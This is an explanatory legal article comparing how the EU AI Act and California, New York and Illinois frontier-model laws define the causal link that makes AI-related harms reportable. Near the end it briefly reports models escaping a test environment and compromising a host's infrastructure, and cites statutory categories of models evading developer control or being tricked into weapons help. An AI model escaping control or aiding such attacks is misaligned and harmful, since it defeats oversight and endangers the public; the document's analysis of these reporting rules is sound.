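# "Directly or indirectly" and "materially contribute": how EU and US state law decide which AI-related harms must be reported

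## The two legal tests and the ideas of causation behind them

The European Union and several US states require companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a public authority when their technology plays a part in certain serious harms. The EU's rules are in its general AI law, the AI Act of 2024. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, roughly the largest general-purpose ones. The EU and the states use different words to define how closely the AI must be connected to the harm before a company has to report it, and the wording affects which events reach a regulator.

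Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, the chatbot says yes, and the person takes both and dies. The answer is connected to the death, but so are other factors. The pharmacy sold both medicines without comment, the person never read the leaflets, and the developer released the chatbot with weak checks on medical questions. A reporting law that didn't specify how closely an AI system must be connected to a death would either cover every death of someone who had recently used a chatbot or let each company decide which deaths to report.

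EU law requires serious incidents to be reported. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system, or an incident involving one, that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or any of a short list of other serious harms.

The state test uses the words "materially contribute". In California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a catastrophic risk is a material and foreseeable risk that a company, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind (quoted from AGORA's archived copy, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). When such a risk comes true, the resulting harm is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible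 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definition. One death from bad medical advice is far below that threshold and isn't a listed kind of incident, so the medicine example can illustrate only the causal part of the state test.

### Whom the tests bind

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name. High-risk systems are those in uses the Act regulates strictly, such as recruitment or medical devices. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened. The duty applies regardless of revenue, so it covers a twenty-person firm that sells software for screening job applicants.

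The Act also binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models.

As of December 2026, only the reporting duty on general-purpose models applies. The Digital Omnibus amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. As a result, the reporting duty for high-risk systems begins on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according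 to the National Law Review. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so in the medicine example the EU duty to report would most likely arise through the chatbot's underlying model. Article 55 puts that duty on the provider of the *model*, while the Act defines a serious incident by what an AI *system* does, and a system is a finished product, such as a chatbot. The difference hardly matters when one company makes both. But if a start-up builds a health app on another company's model and the app gives the fatal answer, the model's provider may never hear about the death.

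The Omnibus partly simplifies where reports go. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now exclusively supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive the serious incident reports for them.

The states define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A firm that only builds an app on someone else's model does not qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a further category, the large frontier developer, with annual gross revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

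In both California and New York, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report would break the law without facing a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

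### Five ways of thinking about a cause

The simplest idea is the but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. The chatbot's answer is a but-for cause of the death if the person would have asked a pharmacist without the chatbot's reassurance, but not if they would have taken the medicines whatever it answered. This idea is part of the EU test. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the standard for a direct link in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents as a "but for" test. The guidance formally covers only high-risk systems, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that it does not address the separate duty on general-purpose models.

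But-for reasoning can include too much. The person would also have lived if the phone company had failed to carry the message, but no one thinks the phone company should have to report the death. It can also exclude too much. Suppose the person consulted two chatbots from different companies, and either one's reassurance would have been enough to lead to the death. On a strict but-for test, neither answer caused the death, because the other would have led to it anyway.

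US tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, has a substantial factor test that handles cases like this better. Under this test, a cause must have contributed more than trivially to the harm. Both chatbots' answers did, but a vague remark about medicines in a chat months earlier, which the person had half forgotten, probably did not. The test is closer to but-for reasoning than it sounds, at least in California, where courts generally still ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, except when each of two causes was sufficient alone.

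The closely related contribution test attributes harm to an actor whose part in causing it was large enough, even if others also caused it. If one of the medicine packets carried a misleading label, the chatbot's developer could still count as a contributor alongside the manufacturer. The state laws set the threshold with the word "materially", which neither California's nor New York's text defines. A judge used to the substantial factor test might take it to mean "more than trivially", but "material" can also mean "important", which would require a larger contribution.

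Foreseeability concerns what a careful developer could have predicted, and it can limit responsibility even where the causal chain is complete. People often ask chatbots about medicines, so a death from a wrong answer is foreseeable. If the person had instead tripped and died while fetching their phone to read the answer, the chatbot would be a but-for cause of the death, but hardly anyone would call that a foreseeable danger of medical advice. The state definition of catastrophic risk includes the word "foreseeable", but the EU's definition of a serious incident does not.

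A harm may also involve an intervening actor, a person whose own choice comes between the AI's output and the harm. In the example, this is the person who decided to take the medicines, or a carer who read the answer and handed them over. US courts do not treat every such choice as breaking the chain of causation, and much depends on whether the choice was predictable. It is easy to predict that a carer will trust the chatbot, but much harder to predict that one will spot the mistake and use it to poison a patient. In the EU test, the word "indirectly" leaves room for harms that result from another person's decision.

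### Reporting a harm and paying for it

Most of these ideas developed in lawsuits, where a finding of causation can leave the defendant liable for the harm, which usually means paying for it. A reporting duty serves a different purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announces the draft guidance, lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust, but does not include compensating the dead person's family. In SB 53, California's legislature similarly reasoned that timely reports let the government monitor and respond to dangers as they emerge. According to act legal, the Commission's position is that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

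An unnecessary report is also likely to do less harm than a late one. If the developer reports the death and a post-mortem later finds an unrelated heart defect, an official has had to read an extra form, but if the developer waits for proof, the chatbot may keep giving the same answer to other people for months. This is the main argument for requiring a looser causal link for reporting than for damages. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, where a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough.

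*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that understanding why an AI system misbehaved takes a thorough investigation. Often nobody outside the company can begin one until they know that something happened. A reporting duty that started only once the cause was certain would therefore come too late for much of what reporting is meant to achieve. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, makes the related argument that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from a shared factual record, which people can also use when they argue about blame afterwards.

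The New York text explicitly separates reporting from liability. It gives private individuals no right to sue over violations of the Act, and it leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. So a company could report an incident and later deny in court that it caused the damage, without contradicting itself. Both state laws also preserve rights and remedies under existing law, so a bereaved family could still sue, and their claim would be decided under tort law as before.

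Still, reporting is not completely separate from liability. A report puts dates and facts in writing, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use them. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists and competitors cannot simply request them, but the exemption does not guarantee that a court will never see them. A cautious legal department therefore has some reason to read the reporting trigger narrowly, even if reporting assigns no blame.

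The EU has a separate dispute over liability for AI. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with MEP Brando Benifei covers the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Neither the withdrawal nor the debate changes what a provider has to report under the AI Act.

### What has to do the causing

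The two tests also differ in what they count as the cause. Under the AI Act, the cause is an incident or malfunction of an AI system. Under the states' main definition, it is the developer's act of developing, storing, using or deploying a model. In the medicine example, the EU question is whether the chatbot's wrong answer led to the death, and an investigator would start with the conversation and the post-mortem. A state-style question would be whether the company's decision to release the model contributed to the death.

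The difference shows when nothing has gone wrong with the AI. Suppose the chatbot correctly warned against the combination and the person misread the warning. There was no malfunction, but it is harder to say whether there was an "incident", because Article 3 defines "serious incident" without defining "incident" on its own. The state wording applies to a deployment whether or not the model worked properly, so the dispute would be over whether the deployment contributed materially and foreseeably to the harm.

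Criminals might also copy a model from a badly guarded server and use it to attack a power grid. The developer's "storage" of the model is one of the activities the state laws name. The EU definition has no equivalent term, so it would have to apply through an incident involving an AI system, perhaps the one the thieves were running.

In one exclusion, the state texts apply the test to the model rather than to the developer's conduct. They exclude harm that arises when a model runs together with other software, provided the model itself "did not materially contribute" to it. Testing the model usually gives the same result as testing the developer's conduct, but not always. Suppose a developer carelessly gives a criminal group access to its model, and the group uses it only to translate a few emails while ordinary hacking software does the damage. The developer's conduct would be open to much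 criticism, but the exclusion would probably apply because the model itself added very little.

The tests also differ in timing. The EU definition starts from a harm that has occurred, while the state definition starts from a risk that exists before any harm. Under the state definition, a harm becomes reportable when it results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A frontier developer in California therefore has to trace a disaster back to its model and also decide whether the risk was foreseeable and material beforehand, because on this wording a disaster that nobody could have foreseen does not result from a catastrophic risk.

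## 2017 to 2025: how the EU arrived at "directly or indirectly" and explained it

The phrase "directly or indirectly" was already in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires manufacturers to report faults that injured a patient and faults that could have done so. The Commission's first version of the AI Act, in 2021, also covered both actual harms and near misses (events that could have caused reportable harm but did not). The version that became law in 2024 no longer covered near misses.

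### The medical device precedent

The 2017 Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. *Medical Devices*, a page from Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, reproduces this wording and that of a companion 2017 regulation on laboratory tests.

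Many devices can't injure anyone by themselves. A blood analyser only produces a number, and if the number is wrong, the harm comes when a doctor acts on it or sees no reason to act. The Medical Device Coordination Group is made up of representatives of the member states, and its *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) gives misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and unsuitable or missing treatment as examples of indirect harm. The manufacturer has to report such harm even though a doctor's decision comes between the device and the injury. The regulation on laboratory tests defines an incident to include harm from a medical decision based on a device's results.

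Most AI systems resemble the blood analyser. They produce scores, rankings or text, and the harm depends on what somebody does next.

The device rules also require only a fairly weak causal link. A manufacturer must report unless it can reasonably rule out its device as a contributing cause. If a patient was using several devices and drugs, the Medical Device Coordination Group tells the manufacturer to assume that its product may have contributed.

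The words "might have led" cover near misses. The manufacturer has to consider whether death or serious injury could have followed in "less fortunate" circumstances, for instance if nobody had stepped in or if the patient had been frailer. If a software error makes an infusion pump deliver ten times the right dose and a nurse stops it within seconds, the manufacturer must report a serious incident even though the patient is unharmed. Lesser faults go into its quality records and trend reports.

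### How the near misses dropped out

The European Commission, the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament each defined a serious incident differently in their versions of the AI Act. The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its version on 6 December 2022, and Parliament voted on its version on 14 June 2023. These dates come from the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a paper that prepared the final negotiations.

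| Text | Near misses included? | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, 2017 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Yes | Serious | Not listed |
| Council version, 2022 | No | Serious and irreversible | Breach of EU obligations that protect rights |
| Parliament version, 2023 | Yes | Serious | Breach of the rights themselves |
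| AI Act, 2024 | No | Serious and irreversible | Infringement of EU obligations that protect rights |

The 2021 proposal adopted the medical device wording almost unchanged and applied it to more kinds of harm, including damage to property and the environment. The Council deleted "might have led or might lead", added malfunctions and fundamental rights, and required that a disruption of infrastructure be irreversible. Parliament also added malfunctions and fundamental rights, but it kept "might have led or might lead" and did not require the disruption to be irreversible.

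The Act's final text is the Council's with small wording changes. For example, "damage" became "harm", and "management and operation" of infrastructure became "management or operation".

A system that ranks emergency calls, a use the Act classifies as high-risk, illustrates the effect of the deletion. If the software rates a heart attack as a minor complaint, the dispatcher follows the ranking and the caller dies, the provider has a serious incident to report. If an experienced dispatcher overrules the software and the ambulance arrives in time, the provider has nothing to report, although the software made the same mistake. The 2021 proposal would have covered both events. The Act still requires the provider to collect and review experience from its system's use, so the provider may well learn of the error, but this definition does not require it to tell an authority.

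There is a reasonable case for deleting near misses. A pump seldom fails, but software that ranks thousands of calls probably gets some of them wrong every week, and many of those mistakes might have hurt someone with worse luck. Authorities could receive more reports than they can read. But without reports of near misses, they learn of a flaw only after it has done harm. That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which lists an early warning system first among the purposes of reporting. The legislators could instead have kept only the near misses that might have killed or seriously injured someone, which is roughly the threshold in the device rules.

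Parliament added a category to the Act called "widespread infringement", an unlawful act or omission that "has harmed or is likely to harm" the collective interests of people in several member states. Article 73 sets a special deadline for reporting one. The European Commission's draft guidance applies this deadline only to widespread infringements that are also serious incidents. On that reading, a near miss would not have to be reported just because it was an infringement likely to cause harm.

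### The OECD's version

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published its own definition of an AI incident in May 2024. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses the term for an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm.

The shared phrase does not independently support the EU's choice, because Perset and Aranda based their definition partly on the one the EU was then negotiating. Irina Orssich of the European Commission also co-chaired the expert group that helped develop the OECD definition. The Commission has since quoted that definition in its draft guidance, and it aims to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

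The OECD kept near misses under a separate name, "AI hazard", which covers any event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. A hazard is serious if the possible result is a death or something comparable, so the case of the heart attack that the dispatcher caught would be a serious hazard. Each government can then choose to collect reports of incidents, hazards or both.

Its definition also covers more causes of harm. "Development" can cover harm that occurs before anyone uses the system, such as copyright infringement during training. "Use" includes deliberate misuse and other uses outside the system's intended purpose. The definition also refers to a "series of events", so many small incidents can add up to a serious one. The EU definition, in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, does not include that phrase. A company could therefore argue that it does not have to report a thousand minor errors,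 because each is a separate minor incident.

### What has to go wrong

The EU definition begins with "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". The Act doesn't define "incident", so the European Commission looked for common elements in other EU laws and proposed that an incident is an unplanned deviation in how the system performs. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended, or to reach the performance the provider states in its technical documentation. The Commission advises against treating the distinction as strict, and gives the same examples for both terms, namely misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

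The Act's text does not settle whether an incident has occurred when a chatbot correctly warns against combining two medicines and the person misreads the warning. On the Commission's reading, there was probably no incident, however bad the outcome, because the chatbot did not deviate from its normal performance.

The reading works less well for discrimination. One of the Commission's examples of a reportable case is a lending model that uses postcodes and therefore keeps rejecting applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. Such a model may be doing what its developers built it to do. It has "deviated" only if it is measured against what the law requires or what the provider promised. The Commission plainly wants such cases reported, so its proposed meaning of "incident" is probably too narrow for its own purposes.

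### What "directly or indirectly leads to" covers

The draft guidance uses but-for reasoning for causation. An incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it.

The words "in its concrete form" matter when a similar harm would have happened anyway, but later or in a milder form. Suppose a patient with terminal cancer would have lived until November, but a wrong recommendation from an AI system leads to her death in March. She would have died anyway, but not in March, so the recommendation is a cause of the death that happened. The words do not help when two chatbots give the same fatal advice and either answer alone would have been enough to cause the death.

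Causation can also be indirect, which the European Commission explains as "secondary effects". It gives four examples:

- An AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a physician relies on the analysis, makes the wrong diagnosis or treatment decision and harms the patient.
- A system rates a patient as low-risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
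- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, which leads to the refusal of a loan.
- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed the first check.

In all of these examples, the harm happens because someone relies on the system's output. A professional who trusts the AI does not break the causal chain, just as a doctor who trusts a faulty blood test does not break it under the device rules. The example of the low-risk patient also illustrates the but-for test. If the doctor would have missed the condition anyway, the AI system made no difference to the harm and its provider has nothing to report.

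The Commission's draft guidance requires a stronger causal link than the device law from which the phrase was taken. A device manufacturer has to report if its product may have been a contributory cause, even one among several. Under the draft guidance, which applies a but-for test, an AI provider has to report only if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the system's error. If a tired doctor, a missing test result and a wrong AI score all contributed to a death, the device test points clearly towards a report. Under the but-for test, the provider could argue that the doctor would have made a mistake even without the score.

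None of the examples involves a person using the AI to hurt someone. In a separate paragraph on misuse, the European Commission limits both direct and indirect causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors by users.

The Act describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. An employer who buys software for screening warehouse workers and uses it to screen nurses is misusing it in a way the provider could have expected. Typing the wrong scores into the system by hand is probably the sort of error the Commission wants to exclude.

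Article 3(49) itself contains no such limit, so the draft guidance adds a form of foreseeability to the EU test. The state laws also include foreseeability in their definition of catastrophic risk, but they apply it to the risk of catastrophe, while the draft guidance applies it to the way people use the system. Under the guidance, a result of an AI system's error could therefore count even if nobody expected it, provided that people were using the system in an ordinary way.

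It remains unclear how the limit applies to criminals. Suppose a carer asks a chatbot which medicines are dangerous together, in order to poison a patient. This misuse is foreseeable in the ordinary sense, because developers know that some people will try such things. But the Commission gives no example of deliberate harm, and a provider could call the poisoning merely a wrong use. The OECD definition avoids the problem because it includes intentional misuse, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

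### The four harms

**Death or serious harm to health.** One death is enough. For injuries and illness, the European Commission adapts the list in the medical device guidance: life-threatening conditions, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a stay in hospital, treatment needed to prevent such outcomes, and chronic disease. It adds "serious psychological disease" alongside chronic disease. A psychological disease is serious when it impairs significant life activities, such as day-to-day functioning. This could matter a good deal for chatbots, because if a user developed delusions over months of conversation and could no longer work, the illness would qualify as a harm. The provider would still have to consider whether the chatbot led to it.

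**Disruption of critical infrastructure.** The Act requires "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The demanding word is "irreversible". The Commission's indications of an irreversible disruption include:

- a need to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the loss of specialised equipment that is hard to replace
- contamination of water, soil or air
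- the loss of records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore
- the permanent loss of a rail junction or power substation that would take years to replace
- the loss of a satellite

By comparison, "serious" is easy to satisfy, since the Commission's examples include a disruption of social and economic activities. If an AI system's error cut power to a city for two days and engineers then simply switched it back on, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. The blackout would fit this category under Parliament's version but not under current law. A death during the blackout would fall under the first category, as an indirect result.

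**Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.** This clause does not include the word "serious", so read literally it could require a report whenever an AI system breaks any EU law that protects rights, even if the breach is a minor violation of data protection law that affects one person. The European Commission reads it much more narrowly and would count only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

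The Commission argues that the duty applies only to "serious" incidents, so an infringement must also be serious to count, and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. This is partly persuasive, because the OECD wrote "serious" into the matching clause of its own definition, and it is hard to believe that the EU wanted a report on every small breach. But an infringement can be serious without being large. If a biometric system misidentified one man and he spent a month in jail, most people would call the violation of his rights serious. The statute contains nothing about scale, but the draft would leave his case out of this category.

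The limit also fits badly with the Commission's earlier examples of indirect causation. A wrong credit flag that leads a lender to refuse one person a loan shows how an AI system can cause harm through somebody else's decision, but it would be a serious incident only if the same thing happened to many others.

The clause refers to obligations elsewhere in EU law, so it can come to cover more without any change to Article 3(49). In July 2026, the EU added to the AI Act a ban on certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists severe risks to fundamental rights among the reasons for the ban. Someone who broke the ban on a large scale would therefore probably infringe an obligation of the kind the clause describes.

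**Serious harm to property or the environment.** For property, the European Commission mainly considers whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a €20,000 lift, that is €1,000, far below the $1 billion in the state laws. Cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods, permanence and knock-on effects also count.

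This approach is easier to apply to broken machines than to lost money. If an AI agent emptied a small firm's account through a string of bad trades, no physical object would have lost its usefulness. The OECD expressly counts financial harm as harm to property. The Commission mentions "economic impact" but explains it in terms of repair, replacement and usability, so it is unclear whether purely financial loss counts.

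For harm to the environment, the Commission refers to the directives on environmental liability and environmental crime. The relevant factors are the original condition of the affected place and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

### When another law already requires a report

Article 73 does not require providers to report everything the definition covers. Where another EU law already has an equivalent reporting rule, Article 73 often requires the provider of a high-risk system to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission applies this limit to AI in medical devices, much critical infrastructure and parts of finance. Article 73 does not apply to AI components in cars and aircraft, which have their own regimes.

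This makes the Commission's examples somewhat less relevant in practice. Software that analyses medical images will usually be a medical device, so if it misleads a physician and a patient is harmed, the manufacturer reports to the medical device authorities under the 2017 regulation. The example explains what "indirectly" means, but such events will seldom be reported under the AI Act's own system.

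It also means that near misses can still be reportable for some AI. If a radiologist notices that software missed a tumour, the manufacturer may still have a serious incident to report under the device rules, because a less careful radiologist might have trusted the software. The AI Act requires no report when a dispatcher notices that software missed a heart attack. In both cases the error endangered a patient and a professional caught it, but the reporting duties differ because the products fall under different laws.

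For infrastructure, the remaining duty concerns cases such as a system that uses a stand-in for household income to decide who loses electricity during shortages. The Commission gives this as a possible serious incident because poorer areas would systematically lose power, in violation of the right to non-discrimination. Another of its examples is a system that schedules water pipe replacements and delays safe water for disadvantaged ethnic groups. In sectors like these, whether an incident must be reported depends almost entirely on the rights clause, so the Commission's requirement of large scale matters more than it might seem to.

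### Vague terms and a guidance that is still a draft

Companies complained about the definition early on. DLA Piper reports "broad industry criticism" of terms that the Act leaves undefined or describes vaguely, which makes it hard to set up compliance and reporting systems around them. The European Commission responded with the draft guidance. Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* says the aim is to enable providers "to clearly determine whether they are obligated to report", and asks companies and others for practical examples and for points that still need clarifying.

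The draft only partly achieves that aim. A power company can apply the indications of irreversibility, and the examples make clear that a doctor's reliance on an AI system doesn't end the provider's responsibility to report. But the requirement of "large scale" replaces one undefined term with another, since the Commission gives no number or share of people affected. The draft is also visibly unfinished. For instance, its list of serious environmental harms ends in a bracketed ellipsis.

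Companies had until 7 November 2025 to comment on the draft, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The European Commission appears not to have published a final version by December 2026, and its page on the guidance has only the draft. The Commission has less reason to hurry now that the reporting duty for high-risk systems does not begin until December 2027.

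In the Digital Omnibus, legislators amended Article 3 to redefine "safety component" and add definitions of small and mid-sized companies, but they left the definition of a serious incident unchanged, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union. Even final guidance would not settle what the definition means, because only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law, as the Medical Device Coordination Group notes about its own document.

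### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The draft guidance leaves aside general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission acknowledges that Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" for AI systems but not for models, and points to the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. Commitment 9 in the code's Safety and Security chapter gives providers a way to show that they comply with the reporting duty in Article 55. The Commission has also published guidelines on how it applies "serious incident" to these models and, as act legal notes, a separate reporting template.

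The Code applies the definition to models rather than systems, so the test is whether a model's involvement led to the harm. This suits companies whose models run inside thousands of other firms' products. The Code's categories follow the harms in Article 3(49) but add serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

That addition goes beyond the statute, at least if Article 3(49) governs Article 55, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms. A breach could lead to one of them, for instance if intruders exposed the personal data of millions of users and so infringed data protection law on a large scale. But if thieves copy a model's weights and do nothing with them, nobody has died, no infrastructure has failed and the developer can still use its model. The theft would hardly be serious harm to property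 under the Commission's approach, which focuses on whether the owner can still use the thing. It is closer to a near miss, an event that "might lead" to something much worse. For the most capable models, the Code therefore restores part of what the Council deleted in 2022.

Article 3 supplies definitions for the whole Act, so the more natural reading is that "serious incident" means the same four harms throughout, and that signatories to the Code commit to something extra. It could be argued instead that the Code doesn't go beyond the Act, because the definition concerns systems and may not fix what "serious incident" means for a model. The Act also treats the risks of these models more broadly than those of ordinary products. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes the models' systemic risks as including "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects as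 well as actual ones.

The difference began to matter in practice in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A developer that has signed the Code has committed to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no other harm follows. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 but could argue that a breach alone is not one of the harms the law lists.

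## 2024 to 2026: how US states arrived at "materially contribute"

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill's central term was "critical harm", which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or comparably grave harm that a model had "caused or materially enabled". Enabling a harm means making it possible, so a model that only helped with an attack might not have met this test.

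New York's legislature used the same words in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, used "materially contribute" instead. By July 2026, New York and Illinois had adopted California's wording.

### New York's rule for harm done by a person

The June 2025 version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

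The Act then added a rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only under three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Reasonable steps, such as a different design, better security or safety protocols, could have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

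Suppose a man pretends to be a student, persuades a chatbot to help him make a nerve agent, and injures 150 people with it. If he could not have made it alone, the chatbot's release was probably a substantial factor. Foreseeability is harder to judge because developers know that some people will try this, but "probable consequence" suggests something more likely than a known possibility. The condition about prevention would depend on whether a better filter would have caught the disguised request. If the developer could show that no reasonable filter would have caught it, the 150 injuries would not be a critical harm under the Act.

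The rule would have applied to almost every attack with a weapon, because a person releases the weapon, but it would seldom have mattered when a model acted alone.

This rule suits a lawsuit better than a reporting duty. In US product liability cases, plaintiffs often have to show that a safer alternative design existed, which is reasonable when the court is deciding who pays. But a company that reported an attack under this rule would come close to admitting that it could have prevented it. The rule also might not cover an attack that no known safeguard would have stopped, even though a regulator would badly want to hear about it.

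The 2025 Act used the same definition in a ban on deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A ban like that needs some limit on which other people's crimes a developer is responsible for, which helps explain the rule.

The reporting duty also covered more than critical harm. Developers had to report a "safety incident", which included four kinds of event that had not yet hurt anyone, provided they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four, which follow a list in SB 1047 almost word for word, were a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of a model. So the developer might still have had to report the man with the nerve agent, as a case of unauthorised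 use, even if it could not have stopped him.

New York's legislators had already narrowed the Act before they passed it. An earlier State Senate text also covered harm from a model's "creation" and applied to models acting with "limited" human intervention. The version that passed left out "creation" and applied instead to models acting with no meaningful human intervention. California made a similar change to its bill a few months later.

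### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what older technology such as search engines already poses. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the report.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published two analyses titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, one of the July draft and one (2025) of the final text, for a hearing on 11 September. Together they show the bill before and after its last round of amendments.

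The definition of catastrophic risk begins with "a foreseeable and material risk". The law doesn't specify who must be able to foresee it. Presumably the standard is what a careful developer would foresee, since otherwise a company could avoid the duty by never testing its models. "Material" presumably rules out remote possibilities, but the law sets no minimum probability. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and those documents could become evidence. A company that had named chemical weapons as a serious risk of its model would struggle to argue that a chemical attack was unforeseeable.

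The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also be what would materially contribute to the harm. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked the legislature to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the enacted definitions contain no such exemption. If a stranger downloads a freely available model, trains away its safeguards and uses it in an attack, the developer's decision to publish the model may still count as a contribution.

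The harm must also involve more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The July draft had set the casualty threshold at 100. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener in a hearing where that number came from. Wiener's communications director later told the newspaper, "We had to pick a number."

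Either threshold is enough, but the two can't be combined, so an attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would meet neither. Property can be intangible, so money stolen from bank accounts should count. A fall in share prices doesn't count, because the final amendments excluded lost equity value.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". The July draft used the phrase "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the difference could matter for fraud. If an AI agent ran the same scam on a million people and took $2,000 from each, the scheme would total $2 billion, but a developer could now argue that it was a million small incidents.

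Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

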